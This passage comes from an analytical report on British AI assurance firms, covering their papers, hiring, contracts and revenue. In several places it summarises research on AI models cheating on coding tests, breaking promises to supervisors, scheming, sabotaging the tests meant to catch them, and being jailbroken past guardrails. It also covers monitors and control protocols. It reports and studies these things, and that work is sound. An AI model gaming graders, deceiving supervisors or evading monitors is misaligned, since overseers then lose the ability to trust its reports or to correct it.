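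They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages) from the reinforcement learning run that built up o3's capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training. Three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better.

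Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the exercise with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and must then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
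| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to this 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted results did not make an honest model dishonest. The model mostly stopped breaking its promise once it believed that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model suffers unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

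A further check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Apollo was not involved in the training. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

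Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the trend comes from one training run of one family of models, and that the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used, which had safety training. The tasks were mostly short, and the rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training recipe a good deal before the method worked reliably, so if somebody tries it on a new model and finds nothing, they won't know whether the model is sound or the documents were poor.

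This work clearly fits the definition of frontier safety research. It examines a frontier model partway through training, it addresses a question nobody knew the answer to, and other developers can apply the method to their own training runs. It also follows directly from the difficulty in the 2025 study, as one would expect of a research programme rather than a series of client jobs.

### Apollo's interpretability and policy papers

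Apollo has also worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for splitting a trained network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into components meant to correspond to the mechanisms the network has learned. The components must add up to the original network, as few as possible should be needed to process any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The method scores how much each component contributes to a given output and keeps only the highest-scoring components active.

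The researchers had not yet scaled the method beyond toy models, and they acknowledge that doing so is difficult. Whether the paper counts as frontier safety research is debatable, since the work was not done on a frontier model. It belongs in that category because its purpose is to make large models easier to inspect, but a stricter reader could exclude it.

Three of the nine papers are about policy and contain no experiments on models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers models that developers use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. It recommends that the tripwires in developers' safety policies, which trigger extra safeguards, also apply to internal use. It also recommends rules on which employees may use such models and for what, with some form of oversight to enforce them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is a report for governments on how people might lose control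 of an AI system. It deliberately does not assess how likely any particular capability is to cause this.

The most recent of the three is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from a developer's staff to AI agents, which is complete when no human remains involved. It divides handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to work on. It also describes a dangerous cycle in which a misaligned agent (one with aims its developers didn't intend) influences the training of its successor, sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem, and so passes on its aims to a more capable model.

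Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's staff read about one in a million transcripts of agents' work, or fewer. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that developers report such figures to the US government under a common standard.

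The paper takes its figures from the developers' own voluntary reports and produces no evidence itself. Its division into three stages and its proposed measures are new, and others can use them. Even where these papers read like rulebooks, they differ from compliance work because they propose rules that don't yet exist. Apollo, which sells monitoring software, could benefit if governments adopted some of these rules.

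The last two of the nine are *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a position paper on the chance to catch bad intentions by monitoring models' written reasoning. Counting only experiments and technical studies as research would exclude the position paper and the three policy papers, leaving Apollo with five.

### Mindgard on guardrails

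Mindgard's paper concerns guardrails, the filters that companies put around a language model to catch malicious input. Such input includes prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested ways of getting both past guardrails. They found weaknesses in current guardrails and concluded that more robust ones are necessary. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on language model security, held in Vienna in August 2025. Hackett and three co-authors were at Mindgard, and the fifth author was at Lancaster University.

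This is applied assurance research. The guardrails are protective systems of the kind a bank might put around its chatbot. The testers looked for failures that no rulebook listed, and the results are public. A way past a filter is an ordinary security problem until someone shows that it can let something severe through. The paper would be a candidate for frontier safety research if the researchers had used the same evasions to get dangerous weapons advice out of a frontier model.

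### Holistic AI, Faculty and Advai

This report has no paper to describe for these three firms, so their entries are blank, but they may still have published some. Holistic AI almost certainly has, because its website has a section called "Papers & Research".

Of the 20 announcements on the company's news list from 2022 to 2024, only one clearly concerns an article by its staff, on the state of AI governance around the world. Others include a safeguarding product on Microsoft's online marketplace, a feed for tracking AI developments, a partnership on New York bias audits and a newsletter on AI policy. The company also received grants from the Alan Turing Institute and Innovate UK, helped the Institute develop a course on assessing and mitigating bias, and sponsored a leading academic conference on fairness. This roughly fits a firm that sells audits and software and keeps in touch with applied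 research. But the list is weak evidence, because companies use news pages to attract customers and put their papers elsewhere.

A single search found no papers from Faculty's safety work. This is the most problematic of the three gaps, because any total that excludes Apollo depends heavily on that work. The work may be mainly testing for clients, who own the results, or the search may have missed existing papers. No search was done for Advai's publications, so it is unknown whether there are any.

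### Conjecture before and after 2023

Conjecture's best-documented paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, November 2022), falls just outside the counting window. It examines which basic units researchers should use to describe a neural network. The usual candidates were single neurons, or directions in the space of the network's internal activity. But directions can't describe how a network uses its nonlinearities, the steps at which its output stops changing in proportion to its input. In many networks, these steps divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and the network behaves like a linear function within each one.

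The Conjecture researchers proposed those regions, called polytopes, as the basic unit and tested the idea on image classifiers and language models. They found that polytopes could pick out regions of activity with a single meaning, which directions generally do not. The density of polytope boundaries also reflected boundaries between meanings. The work was early and fairly abstract, but its purpose was to understand AI systems well enough to control them. If the table started in 2022, it would include at least one piece of safety research from Conjecture.

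The search found no Conjecture paper from 2023 onwards. This suggests that the company has published less than it did in its early years, but one search cannot establish that it has stopped.

Some of Conjecture's research continued at Apollo. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, two of the eleven people who wrote the polytope paper, were also among the five who wrote Apollo's interpretability paper in 2025. Both papers are about finding the right pieces into which to divide a network. Counting papers by firm shows a decline at Conjecture and output at Apollo, but some of the same people were still working on much the same problem.

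### Work that a paper count leaves out

The biggest omission from a count of papers is Apollo Research's testing of models before release. Apollo lists 16 of these evaluations between August 2024 and July 2026, twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The results appeared in the developers' system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models). Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of awareness of being tested that Apollo had seen. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

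It is harder to decide whether this is research. The findings are public and the first evaluations were original, but later ones look more like regular inspections. From November 2025 to July 2026 Apollo assessed six successive OpenAI models. For five of them, its main conclusion was that the model seemed no more dangerous than its predecessors or was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The exception, GPT-5.3-Codex, was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and outperformed the human baseline. An inspection can still find something new, but much of this work now repeats an established method.

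Apollo Research seems to distinguish evaluations from its research on scheming. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as the company's second priority, behind what it calls the "Science of Scheming". Apollo argues that testing today's models can't show what the next generation will do, and wants to study how scheming arises as training scales up. It still considers evaluations useful for suggesting hypotheses and for telling a general pattern from a quirk of one model.

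The count also leaves out shorter notes. In one, Apollo reported that its "precursor" tests, which measure abilities a model might need in order to scheme, were of limited use in predicting results on its full scheming tests. Because Apollo sells evaluations, this unflattering finding is better evidence of a research culture than another positive result would be.

The rule also doesn't cover the contributions Apollo's staff make to other people's publications. Charlotte Stix, its head of governance, led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the governance team contributed a chapter on how the EU AI Act applies to models that companies use internally. The second chapter is legal interpretation, which is about as close to compliance work as anything Apollo has published.

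Every firm does an unknown amount of confidential work. The public may see only a line or two in a system card about a long evaluation. Apollo, for example, ran 26 tests on GPT-5, and its website summarises the findings in a sentence. Clients can restrict publication, and firms have their own reasons not to disclose attacks that still work. Advai may be especially affected because it has defence customers. Published work could understate or overstate how much of a firm's work is research, since private work includes both unpublished discoveries and routine checks.

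Counting papers by affiliation is especially difficult for university spin-outs. Lewis Birch, a Mindgard co-author on the guardrail paper, had earlier co-written a 2023 paper on "Model Leeching", in which an attacker sends many queries to a language model and uses the answers to build an approximate copy. The count leaves that paper out because it is not clear whether any of its authors listed Mindgard as an affiliation. If founders and early staff published under Lancaster University's name, the count will understate what Mindgard's people have published. Apollo has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote at least two further papers on what models know about their own situation, but the table omits both because their affiliations are unconfirmed.

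### Papers as advertising, and who uses them

A paper can be sound research and also bring in customers. Mindgard has launched GuardBuster, a tool that tests whether a company's guardrails work as well as the supplier claims. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and an author of the guardrail paper, promoted the tool with a webinar on how buyers should evaluate such products. A paper showing that guardrails fail helps any company that sells guardrail tests. Apollo also promotes its papers, and partnered with the podcast MLST on an episode in which three of its researchers discussed the reward-seeking study.

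The findings may still be true, but firms will probably prefer topics and results that create demand for what they sell. Results that others have independently replicated, and results that a firm would rather not have found, therefore deserve extra weight. Apollo Research says it published norms on science communication and conflicts of interest in November 2025, but self-written norms are only a partial safeguard.

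Use by others is a better sign of value than the number of papers, and Apollo has the strongest evidence of such use. Two of the reward-seeking paper's eight authors worked at OpenAI, whose staff did most of the training, and the company published an account of the paper on its alignment blog as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Three developers also included Apollo's test results in their system cards. But OpenAI is a partner in much of this research, so its interest is not independent evidence of quality.

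Later research has built on the interpretability paper. Three of its authors, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, developed its approach into a more practical method called stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses simpler components and learns which of them matter for a given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), by a different group, then extended that method to small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

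*Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of security threats, mentions the Model Leeching paper by researchers linked to Mindgard. It describes the attack in a couple of sentences, alongside several other attacks. This shows that specialists noticed the work, but not that anyone used it to defend a system.

There is less evidence for AISI, and the clearest connection is a firm's use of AISI's work. In November 2024 Apollo Research adopted Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI had built and made public, and promised to contribute features to it. Such code may help other testers more than a paper does, but a publication count would not include it.

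## Whom the firms hire

Job adverts give some idea of the private work that a count of papers misses, because a firm can keep its reports to clients secret but has to describe a job to applicants. An advertised job may never be filled, though, and a job title does not show what the work involves. A firm with a settled research team also has little reason to advertise for researchers, so adverts are better evidence of where a firm wants to grow than of what it already does. This section compares adverts from Apollo Research, Faculty and Holistic AI. The search did not cover Advai, Mindgard or Conjecture.

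### Apollo's vacancies since 2024

In a May 2024 advert, Apollo Research sought only research scientists, research engineers and a research lead. Its May 2025 advert, *Evals Software Engineer*, was for someone to build the researchers' testing tools. Apollo had not yet started work on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get round them. By early 2026 it was recruiting for a product team, and by the autumn it was recruiting salespeople.

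Jobera's *Apolloresearch* page listed 13 vacancies at Apollo Research on 3 June 2026, and a copy of Built In London's *Apollo Research* page from 13 November that year listed 11.

| Kind of job | 3 June (13) | 13 November (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Research on frontier models, or testing them | 2 | 2 |
| Research on monitoring and controlling AI agents | 1 | 2 |
| Product and customer-facing engineering | 2 | 2 |
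| Other software engineering | 3 | 0 |
| Sales and marketing | 0 | 2 |
| Governance research | 1 | 0 |
| Security, legal, finance and personnel | 4 | 3 |

At least five of the November jobs are for Watcher, Apollo's tool for monitoring coding agents. One is for a researcher who would attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. In June, three of the 13 jobs were on the product team. Only two jobs in each list are for research on frontier models. One of the two in November is for evaluators who may work on site at a developer, as planned in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

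The two lists allow only a rough before-and-after comparison. Either site may omit vacancies, so the governance job may be missing from Built In London because Apollo filled it or because the site never listed it. Three of the June entries were "expressions of interest" rather than definite openings. Sorting the November jobs also takes some judgement because the site gives summaries without titles.

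Around June 2026 Apollo Research described itself as a team of about 35 in London. By late August its product team had nine people: five engineers, three research scientists and one person in charge of sales. The evaluations team had eight in February. Apollo therefore had about as many people working on its product as on evaluations, though some of the nine may work in San Francisco.

### Researchers and product engineers at Apollo

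In 2026, Apollo Research advertised for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* to do open-ended research. Apollo wants to find "scaling laws of scheming", which would predict how the risk of scheming changes as models become more capable. Useful skills include training language models by reinforcement learning, building mathematical models and turning vague ideas about scheming into experiments. Applicants need no formal background or industry experience. The salary is £100,000 to £200,000.

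The job in Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*, online in February 2026, is closer to running a testing service. The person hired tests models before release, discusses the findings with the developer and automates as much of the process as possible. Apollo puts strong software engineering at the top of its requirements and wants someone who enjoys removing delays. But the job also includes research, such as designing new tests and reading thousands of transcripts to look for behaviour that nobody has noticed before.

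In October 2025 a single Apollo Research advert, for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, covered evaluations, the science of scheming and control. Within months Apollo was hiring for each area separately. This fits its published evaluations, which have become more routine.

The product adverts from August 2026 set different requirements. Applicants for Apollo Research's *Full-stack Software Engineer (Product)* need at least four years' experience of building software that customers use, but no formal background in AI safety. Apollo wants product engineers who can learn about safety, "not AI safety researchers who need to learn engineering".

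Apollo Research's job advert for a *Forward Deployed Engineer (Product)* requires three years' experience and an enjoyment of working with customers. The engineer would spend about 40% of the time installing Watcher and connecting it to clients' systems, 30% helping to win new clients, and 30% on support and product feedback. One sample project is to retain a client who is annoyed by false alarms and may not renew.

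Much of Apollo's recent recruitment is for enterprise software work, which is neither research nor compliance and falls outside all three classes of work. A comparison of only research and compliance would miss this recruitment.

Apollo's two product jobs pay £149,000 to £195,000 in London. Its two research jobs start at £100,000 and have a slightly higher maximum. The research range starts lower because it has to cover beginners, so the difference doesn't mean Apollo values engineers more.

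Some of the product team's work may still count as research. Apollo Research asks applicants for a monitoring research job on that team to have at least two years' experience experimenting with large language models. The company says it intends to publish what it learns about controlling agents, and whether the work counts as frontier safety research will depend on what it publishes.

### Faculty's safety team

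The search for papers from Faculty's safety work found none, so its job adverts matter a good deal. One of them, *Senior Research Scientist*, online in July 2026, is for a specialist in safety evaluations. The scientist would design tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and take original work "from concept to publication". Applicants need a record of doing this and a good grasp of experimental design and statistics.

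A September advert with the same title covers broader safety research, including "goal drift" and ways to make a model forget things it has learned. Faculty wants someone who can examine a model's inner workings, which ordinary customers cannot see.

Both are plainly frontier safety research jobs. Faculty's *Principal Research Scientist* advert also mentions findings in peer-reviewed conferences, so the publication count probably includes no Faculty papers because the search wasn't thorough enough. The advert should be read with some caution, since researchers like to publish and firms have good reason to emphasise publishing when recruiting them.

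On paper, Faculty requires more evidence of past research than Apollo does, but in practice the difference may be small. By November 2026 Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* said the company looked for researchers with direct experience of scheming, deception, control or "model organisms" (models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it), so a self-taught applicant would still have to get that experience somewhere.

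The same Faculty adverts also show that jobs there closely mix research and client work. The July recruit would advise on projects for paying clients, including frontier developers. Built In London's *Faculty* describes a job leading evaluations for those developers that combines designing experiments with "commercial scoping", which presumably means agreeing what the client will pay for. Faculty's *Senior Manager (AI Safety)* (2026) describes a job less focused on research. According to a summary of the advert, the manager delivers tests for government clients and increases sales of safety work, and needs a strong record in consulting. Faculty itself might find it hard to estimate how much of these employees' time goes to research.

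Safety research is a small part of Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture has bought. Faculty calls its safety research team small, and Rocketlist, another jobs site, listed 58 Faculty vacancies on 27 June 2026, including ones for a computer vision engineer and a product designer. If all five safety jobs described here had been open that day, they would have made up about 9% of the list. This is a rough guide, because the adverts come from different months and Faculty may have had other safety vacancies.

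### Holistic AI's engineers

There is much less evidence on Holistic AI. In September 2025 it advertised for a *Senior Full Stack Engineer*, a web developer in "AI Risk Management" with at least five years' experience at technology companies. The pay was £100,000 to £130,000, and the top of that range is below the minimum for Apollo's product engineers a year later. In November 2025 the jobs site Built In showed one recent vacancy at the company, apparently the same job, and the company was advertising it again in May 2026.

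The only other job found was *Inbound Marketing Executive* at Holistic AI. The listing is undated but refers to a successful 2024. The same page describes co-founder Adriano Koshiyama as a research fellow at University College London.

Holistic AI advertised for an engineer and a marketer, as one would expect of a company selling a governance platform. Two jobs are far too few to show that it employs no researchers. The lack of adverts for auditors or lawyers also does not show that it does little compliance work, because if software produces a client's records, web developers will do much of the work behind a compliance service.

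### Movement of researchers

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun's move from Conjecture to Apollo is still the best documented between the six firms. Apollo has since moved away from their field, interpretability, and its research adverts from October 2025 and 2026 state that it is not hiring for it.

Apollo Research used to name the members of its evaluations team in its adverts. The adverts listed eight people in May 2025, eleven in October and eight in February 2026. The fall is mostly due to a change in whom Apollo counted, because the two earlier lists included two software engineers. One of them, Rusheb Shah, was on Apollo's infrastructure and security team in August 2026. Without the engineers, the counts are six, nine and eight. Two researchers on the October list were missing in February and one had been added, but the missing two may simply have changed teams.

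Alignment training programmes are a likely source of recruits. Apollo Research offers no internships, but its staff regularly mentor people on AI safety fellowships, where a beginner could get the experience Apollo wants. MATS and LASR Labs train people for alignment research, but the search did not cover figures on how many of their graduates join assurance firms.

In its job adverts, Apollo Research gives extra credit for experience with Inspect, AISI's testing software, and suggests building tests in it to prepare for interviews. Someone trained at AISI could therefore move to Apollo fairly easily, or the other way round, though none of the adverts names anyone who has. The government has helped Apollo recruit more directly through its AI Futures Grants, which offered up to £10,000 in relocation costs to whoever took the software job that Apollo advertised in 2025.

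### The skills that are in short supply

Participants at a September 2025 workshop held by the trade body techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute described a very different kind of recruit, one who understands risk management, law and ethics, can talk to many kinds of people, and can cope with uncertainty. More than 50 people attended, from assurance firms, other companies, civil society and professional bodies. techUK's *Workshop Round up* (2025) lists skills among four barriers holding back the market, alongside variable quality, access to information and innovation. techUK wants employers to invest equally in technical and governance skills, since no one person can have all the skills needed.

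techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025) explains why such people are hard to find. Practitioners come from philosophy, law, computer science, compliance, social science and business, often by roundabout routes. techUK compares the field to privacy work 20 years ago, before it had recognised careers. It identifies three gaps: unclear roles, no structured career path, and no standard set of skills or training. Employers therefore have trouble telling which qualifications indicate real expertise. Some have given the work to staff they already had, and techUK cites a finding by the privacy association IAPP that 69% of data protection professionals had taken on AI oversight.

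Accountants have reached similar conclusions. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, reports in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) on a panel at which Cari Miller, an American governance specialist, divided assessment into three areas. Checking an organisation's oversight of its AI might suit an organisational psychologist, while checking a system's performance takes a data scientist. The third area is design, which includes how data flows through the system. Miller called assurance a "team sport" and complained that no university teaches it. techUK finds more people arriving from dedicated degrees in AI ethics and governance, but these degrees would not prepare anyone to test a model.

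Gareth James, a partner at the accountancy firm EY, thought anyone assuring an AI system should have used such systems and helped to build them. EY gives its staff that experience by trying AI on the firm's own operations first. This is a sensible way to train an auditor, but it is very different from the reinforcement learning experience Apollo looks for.

Legal and risk skills are most useful when the results have to satisfy a regulator, a board or an insurer. A researcher studying how scheming arises in training has little need to know financial regulation. If employers are short of people who combine legal and risk skills with technical knowledge, the unmet demand is probably for compliance services and some applied testing, where staff apply rules and tests to particular products. techUK similarly describes practitioners setting up governance frameworks, monitoring risks, training colleagues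 and preparing for regulation, and it sees a growing risk that ethics work will drift into "pure compliance functions".

This inference is uncertain because techUK mostly describes people who work at companies that use AI, which are the assurance firms' customers. These companies are likely to buy the skills they lack in-house. A bank with plenty of lawyers and risk managers may want an outside firm only for technical tests, while a small company with no specialists may want everything, including the paperwork. The same skills shortage could therefore bring more technical work to a firm like Mindgard and more governance work to one like Holistic AI.

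## Who pays the firms, and for what

Payments show what work customers have bought from a firm, whereas job adverts describe work the firm hopes to do. The best payment records for the six firms are contract notices, in which a public buyer names the supplier, the price and the purpose. Developers' system cards are also useful because in them the developer confirms that an outside firm tested the model, though the fee stays private. A firm's own customer list is weaker evidence, because a listed company may have bought a large computer system or just sent two managers on a training course.

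| Firm | Sources of income | Confirmed by the customer, the funder or a contract notice | Named only by the firm or in press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests for developers, monitoring software, grants, investors | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Frontier Model Forum | Software clients, without names |
| Faculty | Consulting, custom AI systems, software, training, safety tests | AISI, the Home Office, the NHS's AI Lab | OpenAI, Anthropic, Novartis, National Grid |
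| Holistic AI | Governance platform, audits, grants | None found | "Enterprises", without names; grants from the Alan Turing Institute and Innovate UK |
| Mindgard | Automated red-teaming, investors | Not researched | Not researched |
| Advai | Testing of AI systems, partly for defence | Not researched | Not researched |
| Conjecture | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

"Not researched" marks a gap in the evidence and doesn't mean that a firm has no customers.

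### What the accounts leave out

British companies file annual accounts at Companies House, the public national register, but a small company may leave out its profit and loss account, which includes its turnover. The public can then see how much money the company has but not how much its customers paid. CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd*, a page on a site that republishes company filings, treats a company as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover under £10.2 million, a balance sheet total under £5.1 million and fewer than 50 employees. It lists 15 employees and £1.09 million of current assets for Advai. Endole's *Advai Ltd*, on a similar site, also classes the firm as small but uses a balance sheet limit of £7.5 million.

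Mindgard is a good example of how little such accounts contain. For 2024, Endole's *Mindgard Ltd* lists 11 employees, up from five, and £7.01 million in the bank, but gives turnover as unreported. Companies House's *Company Overview for MINDGARD LTD (14120558)* describes the company's accounts as "total exemption full accounts", which can omit turnover.

Mindgard's net assets rose by £4.47 million during the year. A company with 11 staff is unlikely to have made that much profit, and one of Mindgard's directors is a nominee company of IQ Capital, a venture capital firm. Investors therefore probably supplied most of the money. If so, they were paying for much of Mindgard's work in 2024.

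Companies also use codes to describe their business to Companies House. Companies House's *Company Overview for ADVAI LTD (12540124)* lists IT consultancy, technical testing, and research and experimental development. Its *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED (12962678)* lists IT consultancy and other IT services. These codes are consistent with Advai being a testing firm and Holistic AI a software company, but they are weak evidence because companies choose their own codes, and the codes don't show how much money each activity brings in.

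Apollo's income would be hard to trace even with more searching. Apollo worked under a fiscal sponsor in 2024, and a sponsored project's income normally appears in the sponsor's accounts. It has since become a US public benefit corporation, and private US companies don't usually have to publish accounts.

Faculty is therefore the only one of the six with a known turnover. Endole's *Faculty Science Limited* puts it at £41.73 million for the year to March 2025, up 29%, with 372 employees. The company's cash nevertheless fell by £5.09 million and its net assets by £3.75 million. Endole's figures do not divide the turnover by service or include spending on research. Few companies publish a split between compliance and research.

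### Faculty's customers

Faculty says in its advert for an *Associate (Safety)* that it has worked with more than 350 customers since 2014, in government, finance, retail, energy, life sciences and defence. In January 2026, eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* put the number at over 250. Most of what Faculty sells is unrelated to testing frontier models. During the pandemic it built the NHS's Early Warning System, which forecast demand for scarce hospital resources. It has worked with the government on AI to help with lesson plans and marking, and with the drug company Novartis on planning clinical trials, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture*.

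Tech.eu also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as clients, for whom Faculty checks the safety of models before release. Tech.eu and eWeek were both reporting on Faculty's sale to Accenture, when the companies had good reason to mention famous customers. The claim is believable because Faculty advertises jobs doing this work, but neither report includes confirmation from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Public contracts are easier to check. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* puts Faculty's government contracts at £26.6 million or more, citing official disclosures. The buyers include the NHS and the departments for health, education and culture. Six of the contracts found were:

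| Period | Purpose | Value |
|---|---|---|
| April–September 2020 | Support for the NHS's AI Lab | £2.33 million |
| September–November 2023 | AI safety research for the government's AI taskforce | £487,325 |
| January–April 2024 | AI research for AISI | £1,054,475 |
| November 2024–March 2025 | Mapping the defences of frontier models for AISI | £298,630 |
| August 2025–August 2027 | Trial AI systems to support the "EU Reset" | £1.5 million |
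| September 2025–August 2027 | AI infrastructure for the Home Office | £600,000 |

Details of the NHS contract come from Tussell's *Professional services support to AI Lab* (2020), and the last two contracts appear in separate notices on Contracts Finder (2025). Published values are only a rough guide to what a supplier receives. For example, the Home Office put the maximum for its contract at about £3 million in the first year alone, five times the value of the award.

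Officials also fill in the forms carelessly. They have recorded Faculty as a small or medium-sized enterprise on some forms and said it wasn't one on others. The Home Office classed it as a voluntary, community or social enterprise, which it isn't.

### What AISI bought from Faculty

Faculty's £487,325 contract was with the government taskforce that became AISI, and ran from 5 September to 3 November 2023. The entry on Contracts Finder (2023) links it to the AI Safety Summit, the international meeting Britain hosted that November. DSIT described the work only as "AI Safety Research Services - Link to a unique capability Faculty have". It awarded the contract without competition. DSIT's stated reason, in the notice *AI Safety Research Services* on Find Tender, the government's register of larger contracts, was that only Faculty could supply the service.

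DSIT gave the same reason for the £1.05 million contract that followed in January 2024 (Find a Tender, 2024). The contract's description on Contracts Finder (2024) lists research on multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), a "jailbreaking pipeline" (presumably an automated way of producing jailbreaks), spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), and "bio data obfuscation". The notice doesn't explain the last term, which may mean hiding dangerous biological information, either from a model or inside a prompt.

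Under the contract that began in November 2024, Faculty was to help AISI with threat models, which describe how an attacker might get round a system's defences. Faculty was to map the points where attackers could reach certain closed-source AI systems, the routes they could take and the safeguards in their way. The contract notice describes the partner as "a significant strategic collaborator" of AISI's Safeguards team (Contracts Finder, 2024). AISI chose Faculty from a list of approved suppliers rather than treating it as the only possible supplier.

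Most of this looks like frontier safety research. The systems are frontier models, at least some of the questions were open, and the government classed all three contracts as research services. It is less clear whether anyone else can use the results. AISI could use them in its own tests, which would serve the public, but the notices don't require publication. The mapping contract is a mixed case, since listing the safeguards on an existing product may involve careful collecting more than discovery.

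Faculty sells a very different service to other public bodies under a similar name. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*, its listing in the government's Digital Marketplace catalogue of suppliers, offers risk assessments, safety guidelines, staff training and red-teaming for an organisation's existing systems. Most of this is advice, with some testing. The price is £700 to £3,000 "a unit a day", where a unit is presumably a person. A figure for Faculty's income from "AI safety" would therefore combine its research for AISI with these services.

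The catalogue's prices also give an idea of how much work the AISI contract covered. At £3,000 a day, £1,054,475 buys about 350 days, enough for five or six people working full-time for the contract's three months. At lower rates the team could have been larger, though Faculty may not have charged AISI catalogue prices.

### How much of Faculty's income is frontier work

Faculty's turnover and the AISI notices give a minimum estimate of AISI's share of the firm's turnover. Faculty turned over about £32.35 million in the year to March 2024. All of the £487,325 contract fell in that year, as did 81 of the 92 days of the £1.05 million contract. If Faculty earned the £1.05 million evenly over the 92 days, the two contracts brought in about £1.42 million that year, or 4.4% of turnover. In the following year, the last 11 days of the £1.05 million contract and the whole of the mapping contract brought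 in about £425,000, or 1% of a larger turnover.

These percentages leave out whatever OpenAI and Anthropic paid, and any public contracts missing from the table. The missing fees would have to total about £3.7 million for frontier work to reach 10% of Faculty's turnover in the year to March 2025. Faculty's average turnover per employee was £112,000, so a tenth of its turnover corresponds to the work of about 37 people. That is a lot for a research team that Faculty itself calls small, although its safety specialists may bring in more than the average. Frontier work was probably between 1% and 10% of Faculty's income that year, and the upper figure is a guess.

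Faculty's safety staff belong to a business unit called National Security and AI Safety, which strengthens "mission-critical capabilities" for intelligence and national security customers and also tests models for frontier developers. Even a breakdown of turnover by business unit would combine income from both kinds of work, so Faculty's own accounts might not show how much it earns from each.

### Holistic AI's subscriptions

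Holistic AI's main product in 2023 was a governance platform sold as software as a service, meaning customers use it online and usually pay a subscription. According to Holistic AI's case study on the government's website, customers get an inventory of their AI systems, a red, amber or green rating for each of five kinds of risk, and reports with advice on reducing those risks. Customers can upload data for the software to check for bias, so some of the ratings can draw on tests. But much of the information comes from customers' answers to questions about their own documentation, safeguards and controls. Holistic AI acknowledged that the results depend on accurate answers, which people with little technical background may struggle to give.

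This is mostly a compliance service that includes some established testing. The customer wants to know how well its own systems comply with laws and policies, and nobody outside the company learns anything from the results. Holistic AI earns separate income from the same kind of customer by selling audits, including those for New York's hiring law.

Holistic AI calls itself "the governance backbone for enterprises deploying AI at scale" on its website, where the text under a heading about the trust of industry leaders doesn't name any. Without customer names, contract notices or turnover, outsiders can't estimate how much of its revenue comes from subscriptions and how much from audits. The founders came from University College London, and the company says it turns research into "practical functionality" for the platform. That work would count as applied assurance research if the company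 published its methods. Neither page describes a product for studying severe risks from frontier models, though the platform covers language models and AI agents, some of which customers presumably build on frontier models.

The company has offices in San Francisco and London and serves customers in North America and Europe, so British demand for compliance may have only a limited effect on what it sells.

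### Apollo's developers and donors

Apollo has far fewer customers, and they are far better known. OpenAI received 12 of the 16 evaluations on Apollo's list, so if fees were similar across evaluations, it would account for three-quarters of Apollo's income from testing. Apollo could lose most of its testing business if OpenAI stopped hiring it, while a company selling a governance platform to many businesses would lose little if one subscriber left.

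Grants also pay for some of Apollo's research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several frontier developers founded, runs an AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 organisations that shared more than $5 million. An equal share would be about $455,000, though the grants may have varied a good deal. Apollo's project was to build "black box" monitors, which check for scheming by watching what an AI agent does without looking inside the model.

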